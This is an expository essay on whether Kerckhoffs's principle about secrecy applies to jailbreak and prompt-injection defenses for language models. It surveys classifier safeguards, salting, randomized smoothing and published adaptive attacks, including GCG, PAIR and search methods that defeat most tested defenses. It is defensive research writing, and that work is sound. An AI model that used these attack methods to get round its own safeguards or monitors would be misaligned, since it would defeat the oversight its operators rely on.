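# Kerckhoffs's principle and secrecy in jailbreak defenses

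## Kerckhoffs's principle and the safeguards it is applied to

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a small secret that its users choose at random and can easily replace. Security researchers have applied the rule to much more than ciphers, and the question now is whether it also applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models to refuse certain requests, for example requests for help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent.

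A company may guard its model with a safeguard classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that checks the user's input, the main model's output or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. If the company keeps the classifier's workings secret, it can estimate how well the classifier will withstand attack in two ways. It can count the secrecy as part of the protection, or it can assume that attackers know how the classifier works. The two estimates may differ greatly, and the decision to release the model may depend on which one the company uses. A cryptographer would assume that attackers know how the classifier works. Whether that assumption suits jailbreak defenses depends partly on why cryptographers adopted it.

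### Kerckhoffs's requirements and Shannon's maxim

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, proposed the rule for the French army in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article of January 1883. Armies had by then begun to send orders by telegraph. He observed that a few people exchanging letters for a short time can use many different ingenious schemes, but an army needs one method that many commanders can use indefinitely. These commanders cannot change their conventions whenever they like, and they must not carry anything that would help the enemy read an intercepted dispatch.

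He set six requirements for such a method. The cipher must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. It "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", in the translation given in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023). This second requirement is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. The cipher must also work over the telegraph, be portable, need only one operator and be easy to use.

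Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the material part of the system, the tables, code dictionaries and devices an officer needed to encipher anything, and not to the key. He argued that this secrecy could be lost without any clerk committing treason. If too many people held these materials, the enemy could capture them in any engagement where one of the holders took part. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lérida. The need for secrecy also made ciphers less useful, since it more or less confined them to commanders-in-chief when their subordinates needed them too.

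Some officers thought the demand for an unbreakable cipher excessive. They argued that orders in war matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, and that users can change the key anyway. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for much longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve him. An enemy who has broken one message can also immediately read every later message in the same key. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys essential but warned against counting on it during a long campaign.

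In his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the American mathematician Claude Shannon made the enemy's knowledge of the system a mathematical assumption. He describes a cipher as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂ and so on, one for each key, so that key number i turns a message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. The enemy knows all the transformations and the probability of each key, but not which key is in use. Cryptographers shorten this assumption to "the enemy knows the system", known as Shannon's maxim. Shannon proved, contrary to what Kerckhoffs had believed, that a cipher can be mathematically unbreakable even against such an enemy, provided that it has as many possible keys as possible messages.

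Shannon expected the objection that real enemies often do not know which cipher they face. His first answer was that the theory can treat this ignorance as part of the key. An enemy who is unsure which of three types of cipher produced a message must also guess the type, but three possibilities add little uncertainty compared with the 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways of substituting one alphabet for another. He also called the assumption that the enemy knows the system "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because users must expect the enemy to discover any system eventually.

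### What the principle asks for

People draw three different claims from this history. The first is that designers should build and judge a system as if the enemy knew the method. The second is that they should make the method public. The third, stronger claim is that a sound system has no secrets at all.

The requirement about theft implies only the advice on design. Petitcolas notes on his website that the method need not be public, "only considered as public during its creation". The claim about having no secrets is false even for ciphers, since every cipher has a key that must stay secret. A jailbreak defense has no obvious equivalent of that key. Edward Felten, a computer scientist, writes in Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* that avoiding secrecy altogether is almost never feasible, and that one should be careful about which kind of secrecy one relies on.

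Whether a method should be published is harder to settle from the texts. Kerckhoffs urged the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could copy. Petitcolas's reading therefore fits the numbered requirement better than it fits the article as a whole. But Kerckhoffs favored openness partly for the sake of training, because officers who had learned to break ciphers would avoid the blunders that give away a key. That reason has no close counterpart for a classifier that runs on a company's own servers. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder later made a more general case for openness. "The design should not be secret", they wrote in 1975, in a passage that peter (1993), in *saltzer and schroeder on information protection*, quoted to a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts. They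 thought protection should rest on specific secrets that are easier to keep.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, reads the principle more narrowly in a letter to RISKS Digest (2009). He wrote that designers should assume opponents know the system in detail, but can still try to keep it secret because secrecy is one more hurdle. In his reading, Kerckhoffs did not ask people to publish everything or to hide everything. A former official had told him that the standard assumption at a computer security center of the US National Security Agency was that serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin. Yet Bellovin also recalled that the British codebreakers who attacked the German Enigma machine ran into trouble because they lacked a simple design detail, how the keyboard connected to the rotors.

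Security through obscurity means relying on the secrecy of a system's design or workings as a main protection. According to MITRE's *CWE-656*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, a product has this weakness if knowledge of its algorithms or key data is enough to defeat the protection mechanism. The entry accepts obscurity as "one small part of defense in depth" (layered defense) because it can make more work for an attacker. Eugene Spafford, who helped popularize the slogan "no security through obscurity", grants in CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity* that secrecy often works and objects only to depending on it as the primary protection.

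An outsider cannot tell whether a company's defense depends on secrecy from how much the company keeps secret. Two companies could run identical classifiers and publish nothing about them. The first might have given testers the full design and found the results of their attacks acceptable, while the second tested only with attackers who knew nothing about the design. If the design leaked, the first company would lose one obstacle to attackers, but the second would have no evidence that its defense still worked.

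### The parts of a guarded model

A request to a commercial model typically passes through several safeguards, which vary by product. The first is the system prompt, instructions that the operator places before the user's text and often doesn't show to the user. These may describe the product and list subjects to avoid.

An input classifier then reads the request. Anthropic describes the safety classifiers on its model Fable 5 as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. If the classifier lets the request through, the main model may still refuse it, because its developers have trained it to. Refusal rates vary a good deal between models. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

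An output classifier checks the model's answer, in many systems while the model is still writing it. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a system that has both an input and an output classifier. The input classifier gives the request q a score f(q) between 0 and 1, and the output classifier gives the model's answer m(q) a score g(m(q)) on the same scale. The operator picks a threshold s for the first score and t for the second. The user receives m(q) if f(q) < s and g(m(q)) < t, and otherwise receives a refusal or nothing.

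Lower thresholds block more attacks but also more harmless requests. McKenzie and colleagues set theirs so that each system they compared refused 15% of harmless requests, which they consider impractically high for most products. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Anthropic system flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a month-long trial. In that system, Anthropic replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, because its testers had found that some harmful answers look harmless without the question.

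Account enforcement works over a longer period. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, mentions automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that would not be clear from any single moment. Such batch-level monitoring, which covers many requests or accounts, gives a company grounds to restrict or close an account. OpenAI also applies stricter safeguards to accounts it assesses as higher risk.

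Attackers prize universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions in a domain, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Finding one is hard, but the attacker can then get more answers with little extra effort, roughly as Kerckhoffs's enemy could read more messages after breaking a key.

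Attackers also differ in what they can see. Someone with black-box access, such as an ordinary customer, can send inputs and see answers, but cannot see the weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) or the internal scores. White-box access means having the weights and internal workings of the model or the defense. Kerckhoffs's enemy, who has the whole apparatus and lacks only the key, is much closer to having white-box access. McKenzie and colleagues also classify attackers by how far they can interact with the parts of a defense separately. Their main experiments assume an attacker who can query only the whole system but can see which part blocked a request, and they wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 gave users this level of access.

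### What an operator can hide

An operator can hide a defense's existence, design, weights, thresholds, or prompt text, or which part of it blocked a given request. It can keep some of these secret while disclosing others.

Anthropic's Fable 5 had both visible and hidden safeguards at its release in June 2026. Its classifiers for cybersecurity and biology openly passed flagged requests to a less capable model, while a safeguard for requests for help with developing frontier language models acted without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that these latter safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would limit the model's effectiveness instead of switching to a different model. According to Fortune (2026), critics objected that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it; Anthropic estimated that the restrictions would affect about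 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic had announced the safeguard in the system card and concealed only which requests triggered it. Anthropic's help page for another model, Opus 5, lists frontier language model development among the types of classifier that can lead to a model switch or a block.

The design of a defense covers the number and order of its parts, what each part reads and how the system combines their scores. Anthropic has published much of this. The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe begins with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier built from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. For this traffic, the final score is a weighted sum of the probe's score (0.55) and the classifier's score (0.45). Anthropic also tells users of Fable 5 on a help page that classifiers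 check every request, and lists the topics that trigger them.

Someone who has read the published design still cannot calculate a particular text's score without the trained weights of the probe and the classifier. Predicting whether the text will be blocked also requires the threshold. Publishing the design therefore gives outsiders far less than white-box access.

Prompt text usually means the system prompt, but a classifier can have a prompt too. The best classifier that McKenzie and colleagues tested was Gemma 2, a general-purpose language model whose weights anyone can download. They gave it a few examples in its prompt and no special training. The prompt is nearly the only part of such a classifier that a developer can keep secret.

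Knowing which part of the system blocked a request helps attackers, because it shows them where their attempt failed. An operator could hide this by making every refusal look the same, but that would make refusals harder for honest users to understand. Anthropic expected its biology classifiers on Fable 5 to block many legitimate questions at first, and it lets users see when the system has passed their question to a weaker model. This helps biologists with harmless questions understand what happened, but it gives attackers the same information.

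## Whether a jailbreak defense has anything like a cryptographic key

Kerckhoffs could accept the theft of a cipher's tables and devices because the enemy would still lack the key. The operator of a leaked jailbreak defense is in the same position only if the defense also contains some small secret that did not leak.

Three properties make a key a good part of a system to keep secret. Its users choose it at random from a set so large that nobody can try every member. They can replace it easily, so a leak does only temporary harm. And an enemy who watches the system or even chooses its inputs learns nothing useful about the key.

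In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing machine-learning defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that a defender who relies on a secret needs an efficient way to generate a new one after a leak, and that an attacker who queries the system should be unable to extract any information about the current one. In their example, a defense adds the same random numbers to every output of a classifier, and an attacker can recover those numbers by subtracting the output the classifier should have given from the one it gave. They accept random numbers drawn afresh for each input, as long as the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the system draws them. Petitcolas takes a similar rule from Kerckhoffs's own requirements, that a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace, because each one is a possible point of failure.

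### The parts of a defense as candidate keys

The design of a classifier does badly on all three counts. Engineers choose it because it works, only a limited number of designs do, and replacing it means building and testing a new system. The system's behavior can also reveal it. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the safeguard classifier in chatbots using only black-box access. For each of four classifiers whose weights anyone can download, they computed texts that it wrongly flags as unsafe but that other classifiers should let through. A chatbot that refuses those texts probably contains that classifier. They built 11 chatbots on each of two language models, ten with different classifiers checking the user's input and one with none. For every chatbot, the method correctly determined whether each of the four candidates was present. It requires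 a copy of the candidate, however, so it would not directly identify a classifier that a company had trained from scratch and never released.

The weights are more like a key in that a classifier may have billions of them, too many to guess. But developers do not draw the final weights at random, as they would a key. Training pushes them toward values that give the desired judgments. Two classifiers trained on similar examples can have entirely different weights and still make many of the same mistakes, which is one reason attacks often carry over between similar models. Replacing the weights requires new training and new tests, and each answer shows an attacker how the current weights treat one more text.

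An operator can change the threshold in seconds, but only within the narrow range that stops most attacks without blocking too many honest users. Even a hundred usable settings would be a very small set to choose from. An attacker can narrow down the setting by watching which requests pass, but may not need to, because a text with a low enough score passes at any usable threshold.

System prompts are easy to rewrite too, but a new version has to contain much the same instructions as the old one because the developer wants the product to behave in a certain way. The model also processes the prompt with every request, and its answers can reveal what the prompt contains.

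The remaining candidate for a key is randomness that the operator deliberately adds for each customer, installation or request. Software can draw a random value from a set as large as the operator likes and replace it automatically. How the defense uses the value determines whether users can extract it and whether an attacker needs it.

### Counting designs in bits

Cryptographers measure the size of a secret in bits. A secret with n equally likely values has log₂ n bits. Suppose an attacker knows that a company built its classifier on one of 20 base models, with one of 10 prompt layouts and one of 5 thresholds. There are then 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 possible designs, so the secret is about 10 bits. An ordinary cryptographic key has 128 bits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer that checked a trillion possibilities a second would get through all the designs in a billionth of a second,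 but would need about 10¹⁹ years for all the keys. Shannon treated uncertainty about the type of cipher as a small addition to the key. The 10 bits of uncertainty about the classifier's design are a similar addition, but the classifier has no large key to add them to.

Even 10 bits is an overestimate, because some designs are more likely than others. Many developers start from the same few popular models, and Yang and colleagues cite more than a million downloads for one open classifier, AegisPermissive. An attacker may also be able to guess the design one part at a time. Testing for the base model, the layout and the threshold separately takes at most 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 guesses. A good cipher doesn't let an attacker test parts of the key separately, because a key with one wrong bit produces output as useless as a key with sixty wrong bits.

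A more basic problem with the count is that an attacker can defeat the design without identifying it. If the same jailbreak works against 600 of the 1,000 designs, the attacker can send it without knowing which design is in use.

A formula from a neighboring problem makes this precise. A prompt injection is text, for example in an email or a web page, that tries to make a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of its operator's. The defense that Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) propose in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* puts the untrusted text between two markers and tells the model to ignore any instructions it finds there. For each request the software picks a pair of markers at random from a list of n pairs. An attacker who knows the list and guesses the right pair can write text that appears to end the marked passage, and Wang and colleagues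 assume that this always works. A wrong guess still succeeds with some probability p, averaged over the list. The attacker's chance of success is therefore

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p.

With 100 pairs and p = 5%, P is 5.95%. With 2¹²⁸ pairs, the chance of a lucky guess is negligible, but P is still 5%, because a larger secret protects only against attacks that depend on knowing it.

Their own list had 84 pairs, which gives a little over 6 bits of unpredictability. In tests with 1,200 attack texts based on 12 known methods, the success rate ranged from 1.83% on GPT-3.5 to 8.17% on Llama 3. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) replaced the list with markers that the software computes anew for each request. Each marker contains 96 bits that an outsider cannot predict, so guessing one is impractical. Yet one of their 16 attack texts succeeded in 38 of 100 tries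 on Llama 3.3, down from 88 with the old list. On a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, successes fell from 45 to 38, a difference that could be due to chance.

Dorzhiev and Liu used fixed attack texts that they did not adapt to the new markers, and the model never disclosed a marker in the runs with this particular text. The difficulty of guessing the markers therefore probably does not explain the improvement on Llama either. The model may respond better to the new markers' format. Another text got the model to reveal its markers every time under both versions, but an attacker gains little from that with the new version because the next request has different markers. The 96-bit marker is close to what a cryptographer would want in a secret, but an attack that ignored it worked more than a third of the time.

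### Chosen inputs

Cryptographers assume from the start that an attacker can at least send a system inputs and see its outputs, which is all a company might argue outsiders can do with its classifier. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) recall in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that early definitions of secure encryption considered only properties of the encrypted text and missed attacks in which attackers submit encrypted texts they choose.

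Modern definitions of a secure cipher take the form of a game. A referee draws a key at random. The attacker submits any messages he likes and receives their encryptions under that key. He then submits two messages of equal length, and the referee encrypts one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and returns the result. The attacker may submit more messages before guessing which of the two the referee encrypted. Since blind guessing is right half the time, his advantage is how far his probability of being right is from 1/2. The cipher is secure if every attacker with feasible computing power has a negligible advantage. In a stricter version, the attacker can also have any encrypted text decrypted except the one the referee returned.

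*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar game for language models. The designers state a condition, φ, that every result should meet, and the attacker tries to produce a result that violates it. Separate settings specify whether the attacker can also see the model itself, tamper with its training data or change the text it receives.

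An ordinary chatbot customer already has most of the powers that the encryption game grants an attacker. He can choose his inputs, see the answers and adjust his next attempt, and researchers have broken many defenses with repeated queries alone. A cipher that was safe only while nobody could choose its inputs would fail the modern definition of security. A chatbot operator can also limit an attacker's queries or close his account, which the definition does not count on. That may give real protection, but it comes from the limits and the monitoring, and the operator has to show that they work.

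The game also shows that no choice of secret can make a jailbreak defense separate honest users from attackers the way an encryption key does. In encryption, the sender and receiver have the key and the enemy does not. The honest users of a public chatbot have no key, and the attacker is one of the users. The classifier has to allow a stranger's harmless question and block the same stranger's harmful one, with little more than the text to tell them apart. Passwords and approved accounts do separate people, but they only control who may ask, so the classifier still has to decide what to block.

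### Attempts to build a key in

Researchers first tried to add keys to image classifiers, which attackers can fool with very small changes to a picture. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy explicitly based their defense on Kerckhoffs's principle. They assume an attacker who knows the architecture and the training data and can see the output for every input, but cannot access one secret block. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a defense that transforms each image with a secret key before it reaches the model. To replace that key, the defender has to retrain the model, which is much more work than changing a password.

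*Sitatapatra* (2019) has the more modest aim of preventing an attack developed on one network from working on another with a different key. It suggests that a camera manufacturer could give each bank that buys its cameras a separate key, but that giving every cheap mass-market camera its own key would be impractical.

The security company Sophos has tried something similar with language models. Many companies run the same few models with little modification, so a single jailbreak may work in many products. Sophos' *Getting salty with LLMs* (2025) announced a conference talk on a countermeasure called LLM salting, which Vörös explains in detail in *Locking it down*. Earlier research had found that when a model refuses a request, its internal activity shifts in a characteristic direction. Vörös calculated this direction from the difference between the model's average activity on harmful requests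 and on harmless ones. He then trained the model further, penalizing it whenever its activity on harmful requests lined up with the old direction. The model should still refuse these requests, but with somewhat different internal activity.

Vörös tested salting on two small open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. For each he used 300 jailbreaks produced by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated method that uses a model's weights to find text that gets past its refusals when added to a request. All 300 worked on the original model. After salting, 2.75% still worked on Llama 2 and 1.35% on Vicuna, while scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. By comparison, ordinary further training or a changed system prompt left roughly 40% to 60% of the attacks working on Llama 2.

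These are large reductions, but the attacker in this test could not adapt. Vörös computed every jailbreak against the original model rather than a salted one. He also did not try attacks from one salted model on another, which is the case that matters if every customer is to have a different salt. It is also unclear whether two customers' models would differ much, because the training pushes the model away from a single known direction and the article describes no random draw.

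A salt protects less than a key does. In password storage, a salt is a random value that a website keeps next to each scrambled password. It need not be secret. It forces a thief who steals the password file to attack each password separately instead of looking them all up in one precomputed table. If salting works equally well for language models, attackers will have to repeat their work for each deployment. That would help against someone who wants to attack hundreds of products at once, but someone interested in only one would have to do the work only once.

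Choudhary and colleagues examined known-answer detection, a defense meant to catch prompt injections, whose secret is random and easy to replace. The operator gives a separate model a random string, an instruction to repeat it, and the text to be checked. If the model fails to repeat the string, it has presumably followed another instruction hidden in the text, so the system rejects the text. A string of seven letters has about 8 billion possible values, or 33 bits, and the software can draw a new one for every check. A specially trained version of this defense had been almost perfect against existing attacks.

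Choudhary and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker who had black-box access and knew the wording of the instruction, but not the string. Over 500 different strings, the attack made the detector produce the right one 94% of the time on average. The detector caught fewer than 13% of the malicious texts for six of the seven kinds of task that the attacker tried to insert, and 53.5% for the seventh, summarizing. The attacker did not need to know the string because the model had it in the same prompt as the attacker's text, and could produce the string while following the attacker's instructions. Cipher software does not take instructions from the messages it encrypts, so a cipher key is not exposed in this way.

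Other defenses use fresh randomness that no one can steal in advance. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of a user's request, changes some characters in each at random and combines the model's responses. The idea is that GCG-style jailbreaks stop working when a few characters change. Robey and colleagues report that the defense also resists versions of GCG adapted to it.

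Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, tested SmoothLLM and their own successor to it, which rewrites the altered copies of the prompt into normal language before the model answers. They attacked both with PAIR, in which a second language model writes and revises the jailbreaks. They first reused jailbreaks that PAIR had developed against the unprotected model, then ran PAIR against the defended one. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

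| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM, reused attacks | SmoothLLM, adapted attacks | Lin and colleagues' best version, reused | Lin and colleagues' best version, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98 | 52 | 60 | 20 | 22 |
| Llama 2 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 24 | 28 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56 | 34 | 40 | 12 | 16 |

Adaptation helped the attacker only a little here, which counts in favor of both defenses. But Lin and colleagues adapted only PAIR, so a more determined attacker might do better. Although the attacker could not predict the random changes in either case, 60% of the adapted attacks on Vicuna got past SmoothLLM.

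The "guarantee" in the title is conditional. Let α be the probability that the model refuses one randomly altered copy of a jailbreak, and let N be the number of copies. The majority vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

With ten copies, α has to be at least about 0.89 for a 95% chance of refusal. The theorem is sound, but α depends on the jailbreak, and an attacker will look for jailbreaks that make α small.

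Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that fresh randomness can help an attacker who keeps trying. If a randomized defense stops a given input with probability p each time, it stops all N independent attempts with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.99, someone who sends the same input 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A defense without randomness gives the same result every time, so repeating an input doesn't help the attacker.

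Lucas and colleagues also made three randomized defenses for image classifiers use the same random numbers for every input. Two were no less robust with this change when set up as their designers intended. The third's accuracy on attacked images fell from 88% to 67%, but alternating among just three fixed noise patterns restored it. Most of the protection had come from averaging over several copies or from cleaning up the image. These proportions may not hold for language models, but repeated attempts still raise the chance that a jailbreak succeeds at least once, and the attacker can keep any harmful answer it produces.

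### What remains without an exact specification

These comparisons hold jailbreak defenses to a standard that they may be unable to meet for reasons unrelated to secrecy. A cipher has an exact specification: decryption with the right key must return the original message, and anyone can check that it does. A jailbreak filter has to block harmful text, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers used to decide whether an attack had succeeded by searching the answer for certain phrases. Now they mostly use another language model to judge, which also makes mistakes. Non-experts also find it hard to tell whether bomb instructions would work.

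Rando and colleagues add that there is no natural limit on the form a jailbreak can take. Researchers studying image classifiers could agree to count only attacks that changed each pixel by less than some small amount, and could sometimes prove that no change within that limit would fool a classifier. Because text has no such limit, Rando and colleagues see little hope of building defenses on principled foundations.

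Villa and colleagues favor cryptographic methods but agree that no algorithm can define whether an answer is correct or useful. They take the condition φ as given and prove results about systems that satisfy it. Someone still has to write φ, and for harmful text the practical substitute is another classifier, which makes the same kinds of errors as the classifier it is supposed to certify.

If this is right, it is unfair to criticize a company for having no proof that its classifier is secure, and some rate of failure is not in itself a sign of bad design. But Kerckhoffs's principle does not depend on such proofs. Kerckhoffs asked only for a cipher that was unbreakable in practice, and his requirement about theft concerns how much of a system's strength remains when the enemy knows the design. That question applies to a filter that stops nine attacks in ten as well as to a perfect cipher.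 Answering it does not require a definition of harm that covers every case, since testers can use requests that nobody would consider harmless.

When a cipher's design leaks, its users can keep their keys and carry on, but the operator of a jailbreak classifier has no such easy recovery. If the classifier's design leaks, the operator has to hope that it is good enough against people who know how it works, or else build another. The effort needed to break it may still deter many attackers, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) warns against confusing such effort with the difficulty of breaking a cipher. Some calculations are beyond any existing computer, while others take a day on a cluster of graphics processors that an attacker can rent.

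## The argument for testing defenses against attackers who know them

Because a jailbreak defense has no key to fall back on, its operator should want to know in advance how it would hold up if the design leaked. The direct way to find out is to give testers the design and let them attack. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Attackers can learn how a defense works, through a leak or by inferring it from the system's behavior.
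2. The operator often cannot tell whether they have.
3. A test by attackers who do not know the defense measures its strength and their ignorance together.

It follows that an operator who wants to know how strong the defense is should remove the ignorance before testing.

### How far the premises hold

Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that a defense's algorithm can stay secret, even if attackers can only send inputs and see outputs. Their view is more plausible for some details of a defense than for others. A chatbot's answers can reveal its system prompt or which openly available classifier it uses, but the weights of a classifier that runs only on a company's servers are harder to get. Few employees can copy them, and customers never hold them, unlike the officers Kerckhoffs wrote about, who held their own code tables.

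The operator may never learn that outsiders know a filter's rule, because copying a document leaves the original in place and someone who works out the rule has no need to tell anyone. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, give a further reason to expect operators to learn of flaws late. In their mathematical model, hackers choose whether to examine an open system or a closed one, which costs more to examine. Some would report a flaw and others would exploit it, and the exploiters usually stand to gain more. A hacker's chance of finding a flaw first depends on his skill relative to everyone else examining the same system. The closed system attracts mainly people who expect a gain large enough to cover the extra cost, so an exploiter is more likely to find a flaw first there than in the open system. Park and Park prove that this happens whenever no hacker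 could do better by changing his choice, provided that there are enough hackers and that at least some well-meaning ones can examine the open system for free. They had ordinary software flaws in mind, which a company can usually fix once it knows about them. Jailbreaks are harder to fix, but the same selection could affect who studies a hidden classifier.

A little algebra shows why the third premise matters. Suppose an attack succeeds at rate u for people who do not know the defense and at rate v for people who do. If a share q of attackers know it, the overall success rate is

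(1 − q)u + qv.

A test with uninformed attackers estimates only u. The operator cannot observe q, which may jump after a leak and rarely falls. If v is at least as large as u, v is an upper limit for every value of q. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying only attackers who are unaware of the defense, and regard resistance to such attackers as a bare minimum. The testers can learn the design in confidence, so the operator doesn't have to publish it.

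Knowing how a defense works helps testers only if they use that knowledge to design their attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defenses for image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs after a defense is completely specified, using knowledge of that defense. If the designers then change the defense, they need to test the new version against a new attack.

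### Twelve defenses that had passed their own tests

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 published defenses, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their designers' tests. Three of the defenses add instructions or markers to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are separate classifiers, and two rely on something the attacker supposedly does not know. Nasr and colleagues tested only two of the defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks, and they tested the rest against prompt injection.

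The researchers considered white-box access and two kinds of black-box access, one of which also showed the attacker the probabilities behind the model's outputs. In one of their several methods of attack, a language model proposed an attack, received the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds in each of 32 sessions per task. Training then made it more likely to propose attacks that had worked. It also received the method section of the paper describing the defense. In another method, a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts, using up to 800 queries.

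The trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. The search method raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, from 2% to 96%. It also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four classifiers when they guarded Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

The original designers had mostly tested their defenses with fixed collections of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not adjusted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why this misled them. First, designers often use examples of known attacks to build a defense, so it may learn to stop those examples and little else. Second, attackers keep inventing new attacks, so the ones that matter will differ from any in the collection. In most machine-learning tasks, a system that has learned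 the familiar cases too closely is still useful for the many new cases that resemble them, but an attacker deliberately looks for cases that don't.

The table gives the success rates, in percent, of a fixed attack and the search method on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an AI agent reads text that may contain injected instructions. The rates for Protect AI leave out some tasks that the attacker could not have completed.

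| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

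On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defense, so it could not show whether any defense helped. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made PIGuard and MELON look perfect. Spotlighting and PIGuard did help against the search attack on GPT-5 Mini, lowering its success rate from 75% to just under 50%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates too, but they did not show it.

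They also held a competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search method attempted, the participants collectively succeeded in all 29 and the search method in 69%. The best participant among those who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

These participants did not know that a defense might be in place. Their success counts against the defenses, but it also means that the study as a whole does not isolate how much knowing the design helps an attacker. Its attackers had more time, feedback and skill than those in the original tests, and only some had more information.

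The experiment with MELON comes closest to separating these factors. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any of its actions. This works best if the attacker does not know about the second run. On the model Llama 3.3, the search method succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and the implementation. The attacker's ignorance therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks succeeded even without that knowledge. The attackers in MELON's original tests were too weak, and they also knew too little about the defense.

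### Whether attackers should also have ample computing power

Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs to support assuming that an attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Only the assumption about knowledge follows from his principle, so the one about computing power needs a separate justification. Kerckhoffs required a cipher to be unbreakable in practice, which assumes an enemy with limited means, as do modern definitions of a secure cipher.

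Testers who give attackers ample resources want to find out whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break, and they want the result to reflect the defense rather than the attacker's limitations. This is sensible for research because a tester who stops early cannot distinguish a strong defense from one that would have failed the next day. Ample resources also make practical sense when testing for universal jailbreaks, since one well-funded attacker can pay for the search and share the result with everyone else.

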